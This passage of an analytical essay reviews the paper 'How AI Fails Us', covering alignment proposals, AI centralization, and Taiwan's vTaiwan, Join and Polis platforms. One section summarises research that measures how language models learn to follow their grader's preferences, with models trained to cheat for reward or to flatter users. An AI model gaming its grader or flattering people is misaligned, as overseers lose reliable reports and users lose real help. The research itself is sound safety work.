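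This shows that profit doesn't fully explain the harm, but doesn't connect the harm to the pursuit of human-level AI. Ranking software doesn't imitate a person, and managers chased bad targets long before they had software. The paper also gives money a larger role in its own history of social networks, where it attributes the damage to optimization combined with advertising revenue.

### What alignment researchers propose

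Siddarth and colleagues accuse AI companies of contradicting themselves by trying to build powerful independent machines while warning that such machines could be extremely dangerous. They would instead build limited systems that are closely tied to social life, where they expect Goodhart's law to do less damage. Their main example of optimization going wrong counts against this, because a program that ranks social media posts has one narrow job and is in constant contact with millions of people.

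Some alignment researchers had already moved away from the idea of a fully independent machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to be uncertain about their goals, so that they keep checking with people. To see why uncertainty helps, suppose an action has a 60% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the user knows whether the action would do good or harm, a machine that asks first and acts only with permission has an expected value of 6, minus any value lost by asking. It should therefore ask whenever that loss is less than 4.

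Siddarth and colleagues welcome Russell's approach and say that it undermines the goal of autonomy. But it does this only while the machine is unsure whether acting would do good. If the chance of doing good rises to 95%, acting without asking is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 minus any loss from asking, so the machine should ask only if that loss is less than 0.5. A machine that learned people's wishes well would need to consult them less and less.

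The researcher Eric Drexler proposes building many AI "services" that each do a particular job, instead of one agent with its own goals. Siddarth and colleagues cite his proposal as another alternative to a single humanlike agent. Using services would limit what any one system could do, but a service can still optimize for a bad measure, and people could connect many services into something that works much like an agent.

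Later research supports the concern about optimization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models learn to please their grader, the system that scores their answers in training. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders preferred one style of code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

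The difference in how often the two copies used a style shows how much the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. If a model used the style in 80% of answers when the grader wanted it and 30% when the other authority did, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The measured gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero. In honesty tests, the late version's behavior also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

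The result fits Goodhart's law well, because the model came to pursue the measure itself. It also suggests that more human contact would not be enough. If people's approval becomes the score, a model can learn to win it without helping them. Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained one model to flatter its user, and their test detected it. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, so alignment researchers were finding the problem that "How AI Fails Us" had warned about.

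### Engineers as central planners

The paper bases its argument about power on the claim that pursuing autonomy leads to centralization, with a small group directing a great deal of capital. It says that this group, like Soviet planners, can't know what people elsewhere know about their own needs, so it pursues narrow goals and builds its own values into the system. Siddarth and colleagues extend the comparison by rewriting OpenAI's mission statement, replacing AGI with "universal central planning."

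The main example in "How AI Fails Us" is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which comes to roughly $6.7 million for each of OpenAI's 150 or so staff. According to the paper, Soviet investment in 1975, divided by the staff of the state planning agency Gosplan, gives about the same ratio.

The ratio for GPT-3 alone would be lower, because not all the money was for that model. If a tenth of it was, the ratio falls to about $670,000 per person, though the paper also says the core team was much smaller than 150, which would raise it. The Soviet ratio is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give the number of planners or the amount of money they directed. To match the original ratio, 3,000 planners would have had to direct $20 billion, or 30,000 planners $200 billion.

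Gosplan also planned for a whole economy, while OpenAI had competitors and customers who could refuse its products. A planner who sets a factory's shoe output needs to know who wants shoes, but a company that sells a general-purpose model can leave much of that knowledge to its users, who decide what to ask for.

The concern about values is stronger. The company that makes a model still decides what the model will refuse to do, how much to charge for it and who may use it. Siddarth and colleagues say central control is largely an illusion, since Soviet planners in practice left many decisions to people lower down. But a small group can do a lot of damage with money and power even if it can't control the results.

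### Computing costs and access to models

The cost of computing may explain this concentration better than the desire for autonomous machines does. At the rate the paper reports, the computing power used in large training runs grew about 11.5-fold a year, while the capacity of chips, which doubled every eighteen months, grew only about 1.6-fold. If the cost of a given amount of computing fell only as fast as chips improved, the largest runs would cost about seven times as much each year. Few organizations could afford this, whatever they wanted AI for.

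Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that ambition and cost reinforce each other. Even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies, and the pursuit of AGI widens the gap because its supporters rely so heavily on scale. That seems right, but giving up on AGI would not by itself spread power. The trillions of agents that Evans and colleagues expect would also need enormous amounts of computing power, and a few companies might own all of it. Evans and colleagues want AI systems in different branches of government and companies to check each other, for example by having a labor department's system audit an employer's hiring software. If one supplier built both systems, they might miss the same mistakes.

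Access to AI models has spread more widely than one would expect from the paper's argument. Kim and colleagues could strengthen a feature inside a model because anyone can download its trained parameters. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that a separate group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat for reward, one starting from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the other from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

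Siddarth and colleagues expected competition between China and the West to push both towards central control, but companies on both sides have released models that outsiders can run and alter. Outsiders still need expensive hardware to run the largest ones, and very few could train a successor.

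## What did the authors propose instead, and what came of it?

Siddarth and colleagues call their alternative "digital plurality". They ask funders to support many kinds of technology at once, and decline to name one correct path because they think that would repeat the AI companies' mistake. They replace competition, autonomy and centralization with three other principles.

Complementarity means that technology should work with existing people and institutions instead of replacing them. Participation means that people should help decide what a technology is for, as well as help reach goals that others have set. Mutualism means that many groups develop different technologies, which build on each other and adapt to laws, markets and communities. All three must stay within the limits set by human rights.

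### Which work counts as digital plurality?

The authors sort existing work into three "lanes" by how much of the companies' vision it accepts. One lane has two halves, which appear separately here.

| Approach | Treatment of the companies' vision | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Accepts autonomous, human-like AI and tries to limit the harm | AI ethics, safety research, regulation, basic income |
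| Different abilities | Drops competition with people, keeps autonomy | AlphaGo, AlphaFold |
| Shared systems | Keeps the aim of copying human skills, drops autonomy | Copilot, data trusts, payment for data |
| Full break | Drops the whole vision | Wikipedia, citizen science, online deliberation |

"How AI Fails Us" sorts its examples loosely. It describes AlphaGo as a machine unrelated to human intelligence, although DeepMind made it famous by having it beat a human champion. It also counts safety researchers at OpenAI as contributors to digital plurality, though they might not describe their work that way.

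The paper's most precise example of complementarity is research by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar on training a program to perform well together with a person. Suppose a doctor misreads 10 of 100 scans. One program misreads 8, all of them among the doctor's 10. Another misreads 15, all of which the doctor reads correctly. The first program is more accurate alone, but a doctor working with it would still get those 8 scans wrong. With the second, the doctor could avoid every mistake if they knew when to trust the program's reading over their own.

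Siddarth and colleagues consider work on ethics, safety and redistribution crucial while today's AI companies hold so much power. But they compare it to "diversifying the aristocracy" of France before the revolution, which would have left the injustice in place. They argue that people who do this work tend to treat powerful autonomous machines as inevitable, and so end up on the defensive without a positive goal of their own. The work may also make the companies look more responsible than they are.

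The French comparison holds only if the harm comes from the companies' goal itself, which is the point in dispute. Even successful alternatives such as Wikipedia don't stop a laboratory from building a dangerous system, so anyone worried about such systems still needs safety research and regulation.

### What the authors recommend

To promote complementarity, Siddarth and colleagues want studies of how past technologies affected jobs, so that people can judge the net effect of new ones. Where a technology does harm, they want redistribution and better jobs than the ones it automated. They also call for "rejecting the goal of automating human labor", although they say earlier that automation is not a problem where machines do the work better. These statements are consistent only if automation is acceptable as a side effect but not as a goal, a distinction that funders would find hard to apply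 when judging grant applications.

On participation, the authors want fair conditions for everyone who works on AI, including the people who label data, and payment for data and labor. They also want a community whose data trains a model to have a collective say in its design and use, public credit and a share of any profit. The paper gives no prices. If a company set aside $1 billion a year for 500 million people whose writing it had used, each would receive only $2 a year. A group that could withhold its data might win better terms, which is probably the stronger reason for collective control.

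To promote mutualism, the authors want developers to measure and report how a technology affects the distribution of economic and political power, alongside the environmental and social figures that companies already publish. This is their most original and least developed recommendation. They suggest tracking who gains wealth, resources and decision-making ability, by geography and class, but they give no formula and don't say who would check the reports.

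### A history of alternatives

Siddarth and colleagues argue that people have been building digital plurality for decades. They start with Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Another cyberneticist, Ross Ashby, wrote about "amplifying intelligence" in 1956. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960 and then funded computing research at ARPA, an American military agency. Douglas Engelbart demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968, and Xerox's research center PARC turned these ideas into the modern office computer.

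Several details are wrong. The paper dates Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* to 1954, the year of the revised edition, but the book came out in 1950. It calls Engelbart one of Wiener's grantees, but Licklider funded him. Licklider described the computer as a "communication device" in a 1968 article with Robert Taylor, not in 1960, and it was Taylor who got the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, under way in 1966. Xerox opened PARC in 1970, not 1969.

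A larger problem is that the paper treats AI and its alternative as rival camps, but Licklider also funded AI laboratories. In his 1960 article, he wrote that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and he presented symbiosis as an earlier stage that could last 10 years or 500. His views support the value of working with computers but give little support to the case against human-level AI.

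Wikipedia is a better example, because volunteers write and govern it together. Even here the paper overstates its case by saying that Wikipedia provides nearly half the value of all Google searches. The study it cites, by Vincent and Hecht, measured how often Wikipedia links appear in search results and did not estimate their value.

### vTaiwan and the search for agreement

The authors' most ambitious example is Taiwan. In 2014 students occupied its parliament for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. That December, according to Participedia, the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked a community of civic programmers called g0v to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. They launched the platform, vTaiwan, in 2015.

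vTaiwan combines meetings with online tools, the best known of which is Polis. Polis users submit short statements and vote on each other's, but they cannot reply, which gives them less reason to pick fights. The software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree.

To find such agreement, the developers of Polis take the share of each group that supports a statement and multiply those shares together. In this made-up example, 200 people oppose a taxi app and 100 favor it.

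| Statement | Support among opponents | Support among supporters | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the app | 95% | 10% | 67% | 0.10 |
| Register every vehicle | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple majority vote would put the ban slightly ahead, but multiplying puts registration far ahead because a statement scores well only if every group supports it.

The real dispute, over Uber, began on vTaiwan in August 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes two camps, with about twice as many opponents of Uber as supporters. As people sought votes from the other camp, they arrived at seven statements that almost everyone approved. Audrey Tang, then working with g0v, took these into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. According to New America's *How Tech Tools Helped Taiwanese Activists Turn a Social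 Movement*, this led to the Diversified Taxi Plan of 2016.

One of the seven statements, that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, was too general to commit anyone to much. Others were more specific, such as that drivers should be allowed to work for several companies at once. Polis probably helped both sides see where to start, but officials and companies still had to settle the rules in person.

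Agreement did not guarantee a law either. In 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to break a four-year deadlock over selling alcohol online. They proposed limiting sales to a few platforms, requiring credit cards and having customers collect their orders from convenience stores. The government put this into a bill within weeks, but a new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth".

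### How much did vTaiwan achieve?

By August 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and its website reported "decisive government action" in 80% of them. "The Life of a Digital Democracy", a chapter of Weyl and Tang's book *Plurality*, gives 28 cases and says that 80% led to "legislative action". That sounds stronger than "decisive government action", which could cover a bill that never passed. The small increase from 26 to 28 also shows that vTaiwan had almost stopped taking on new cases. Tang told American researchers in January 2020 that the number had not changed much (transcript on archive.tw, 2020).

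The number of participants is uncertain too. MIT Technology Review says that 200,000 people had taken part in a discussion, and Plurality counts about 200,000 users at the peak. But People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes the 200,000 as the size of a mailing list, which is weak evidence of participation. If each of the 26 cases had drawn as many people as the alcohol debate, the total would have been under 12,000, though some cases may well have drawn more.

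*Plurality* attributes vTaiwan's later decline to the pandemic, the heavy demands on volunteers, the narrow range of topics and the government's freedom to ignore the results. vTaiwan now runs without direct government support. People Powered reports five to seven active volunteers and about 50 participants at each event, mostly well-educated people aged 20 to 40. In a December 2024 discussion of AI regulation, 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop in Taipei, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

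The volunteers presented that discussion to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, and say that some of it appears in the commission's advice on a draft AI law. They admit they have no figures on how many policies they have shaped. They also use AI to summarize opinions, with mixed results. In a debate on fraud, a language model replaced a slang word for people who collect stolen money with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local participants.

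Polis has spread well beyond Taiwan. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations. In the largest, run by the German political movement Aufstehen, 33,547 people cast more than two million votes, or about 60 each. Austria ran five Polis conversations alongside its national climate assembly in 2022. Many people will evidently use such a tool, though this doesn't show that governments will act on what they say.

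### Join, the government's own platform

Join is much larger than vTaiwan and is run by the government. Anyone can start a petition there, and officials must respond to those that collect 5,000 signatures. The government opened Join in February 2015, according to the National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of Join's members. Tang entered the cabinet only in 2016, though Siddarth and colleagues credit Tang, as digital minister, with introducing both platforms.

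The paper says that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million citizens have "participated" in the two platforms. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang more cautiously says that Join "reaches" about 10 million people. Plurality reports that roughly half the population has used Join at some point, but only 11,000 different visitors, or about one person in 2,200, use it on an average day. In the government's survey, 82% of members had visited ten times or fewer, including 20% who had visited only once, and three quarters had a university education.

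Some petitions led to clear changes. A group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 signatures in two weeks for better access to menstrual products, and the authorities approved their proposal in March 2017, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*. RadicalxChange's *The Missing Half of Open Government* describes how officials held workshops with critics and rebuilt the tax-filing system after another petitioner called it "user-hostile". A network of civil servants called participation officers organizes such workshops, and by January 2020 it had handled 60 cases.

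In another interview on archive.tw, Tang estimates that about half the petitions with enough signatures changed a rule or law. Tang says the rate could hardly be much higher, because some petitions oppose each other. In one case, 8,000 people asked Taiwan to adopt Japan's time zone and another 8,000 asked it not to.

In *When does digital democracy work?*, Chen studied 262 petitions and interviewed officials and citizens to find out which petitions succeed. Petitioners did best in areas where new issues keep arising, or where the main interest groups already shared the government's aims. They rarely succeeded where the government was in conflict with social groups, or where experts dominated decisions. Siddarth and colleagues want participation to shift power away from technical elites, but Join seems to work worst in the areas where those elites are strongest.

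*What Predicts Government Responsiveness*, which covers 156 petitions from 2015 to 2018, found that government officials answered more slowly over time but involved the public more.

Even a successful discussion may not settle an issue. In 2018 more than 10,000 people on Join voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and people who committed sexual assault or child abuse. They began in three camps, including one that thought caning too mild, and ended up agreeing on prevention, such as alcohol locks for cars. Caning came up again in 2026 as a proposed national referendum. Focus Taiwan's *CEC approves nuclear policy referendum, rejects caning, traffic fine proposals* (2026) reports that the election commission rejected it in August.

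### The missing measure

Siddarth and colleagues admit that they "cannot provide any empirical measure" of what plural approaches achieve as a whole. They explain that researchers don't yet try to measure this kind of value, and call for work to describe it better. This makes the comparison with AI lopsided, because they judge the companies by wages and productivity but judge their own alternative by selected successes.

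Weyl and Tang do not fill this gap in Plurality. They say that tracing the causal effects of so many projects is beyond their scope and instead offer national statistics for Taiwan, including average growth of 3% a year over a decade, compared with less than 2% in rich countries generally. But electronics and communications exports amount to about 31% of Taiwan's economy, so world demand for computer chips is a simpler explanation for that growth than online deliberation.

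*Strong or thin digital democracy?* (2024), a more skeptical study, looked at a related policy, Taiwan's release of government data in the 2010s. It concludes that the policy gave neither citizens nor civil society groups an established place in government decisions. The best evidence from Taiwan therefore suggests that digital tools can help people reach agreement and sometimes change a rule, if officials are willing to listen. This is a modest version of what the authors hoped for.

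### How people received the paper

The clearest example of press coverage is an article in the magazine Development and Cooperation. It summarizes the argument sympathetically and raises no objections. It lists cryptocurrencies among the good examples but leaves out the paper's remark that they have brought speculative attacks and hacking.

Researchers have cited the paper, for example in *Position*, which proposes testing people and AI together. They found its argument useful, but the citations don't show whether it changed their minds. Detailed rebuttals of the paper are hard to find, and most of the relevant criticism concerns its wider ideas.

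The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes one such criticism. It argues that supporters of deliberation resemble the technocrats more than they think, because both value many points of view mainly for their help in solving complex problems. The objection has some force against Polis, which turns a political conflict into a search for statements that score well. People whose interests really clash may need to organize and win, not just find common ground.

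### The dispute with the rationalists

*How AI Fails Us* criticizes the "rationalist" community, a network of bloggers and readers interested in clear thinking and the dangers of advanced AI. Siddarth and colleagues name the blogs Overcoming Bias, Less Wrong and Slate Star Codex. They complain that AI's supporters are "largely trapped in thinking" that the only response to superintelligent machines is to work out how to control them.

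Two of the seven authors had already clashed with Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex. Early in 2021 Alexander answered Weyl's essay against technocracy, arguing that it lumped very different policies together and that formal methods can protect people from the arbitrary judgment of whoever is in charge. Weyl is a keen designer of formal methods himself, so the real disagreement is about who designs such rules and who can challenge them. He promotes quadratic voting, which Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon uses, as Plurality describes. One vote for a project takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. This lets people show how strongly they feel while discouraging them from putting all their credits on one project.

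That July, Alexander replied to a newspaper column in which Acemoglu said that people should fear the AI that already exists. Alexander compared this view to dismissing a future famine caused by climate change because climate change is already causing hurricanes. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that the comparison fails, because worse climate change is more of the same, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI will lead to superintelligence.

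Alexander was right about the logic, since present harm is no evidence against future harm. Norman's point was reasonable in 2021 but is much weaker now that general-purpose models both write routine code and solve open problems in mathematics.

The paper's picture of the rationalists is also out of date. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Less Wrong, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which goes well beyond working out how to control the machines. Allen signed a separate open letter that year asking for a six-month pause. Some people on the two sides had moved closer together on whether to slow the companies down.

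### What the authors did next

Siddarth has done the most to test the proposals on AI itself. She and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to let the public draft a "constitution", the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers turned the most widely supported statements into principles, roughly half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

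The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. In their 2024 paper *Collective Constitutional AI*, they reported that the public's model showed less bias in nine social categories and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. Participants only influenced how the model should answer, and Anthropic kept control of everything else.

The experiment had a small documented effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The Collective Intelligence Project has gone on to survey people in dozens of countries about what they want from AI.

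Weyl and Tang developed the paper's alternative furthest, in their 2024 book *Plurality*. "How AI Fails Us" quotes Tang at the start of its section on digital plurality. Tang is also a main source of the figures on Taiwan's success, so independent studies such as Chen's deserve more weight.

Allen co-wrote *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), which argues that governments should set out a positive vision of technology for human flourishing as well as react to harm. This takes up the complaint that ethics and safety work is too defensive. Jordan returned to the theme of "How AI Fails Us" in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He argues that engineers who take human thought as their baseline neglect how much of intelligence is social, and he wants a new field of engineering that combines computing and statistics with economics.

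Acemoglu wrote *Power and Progress* (2023) with Simon Johnson, a history of who has gained from new technology. Gans thinks the book's best contribution is its account of how people gain power through persuasion, which also helps to explain why the 2021 paper spends so long on AI companies' slogans. Acemoglu still fears mediocre automation most. According to Bloomberg, he thinks an AI that took everyone's job would at least raise productivity enormously. Crawford has concentrated on AI's use of physical resources, and in a 2024 *Nature* article called for AI companies to disclose how much energy and water they use.

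The authors now disagree about how widely AI will be used. Evans expects trillions of AI agents, while Acemoglu forecasts only modest automation in the near term. They also differ over how closely to work with the industry. Siddarth has worked with a leading AI company, whereas Crawford has devoted much of her work to documenting what such companies take from people and the environment.
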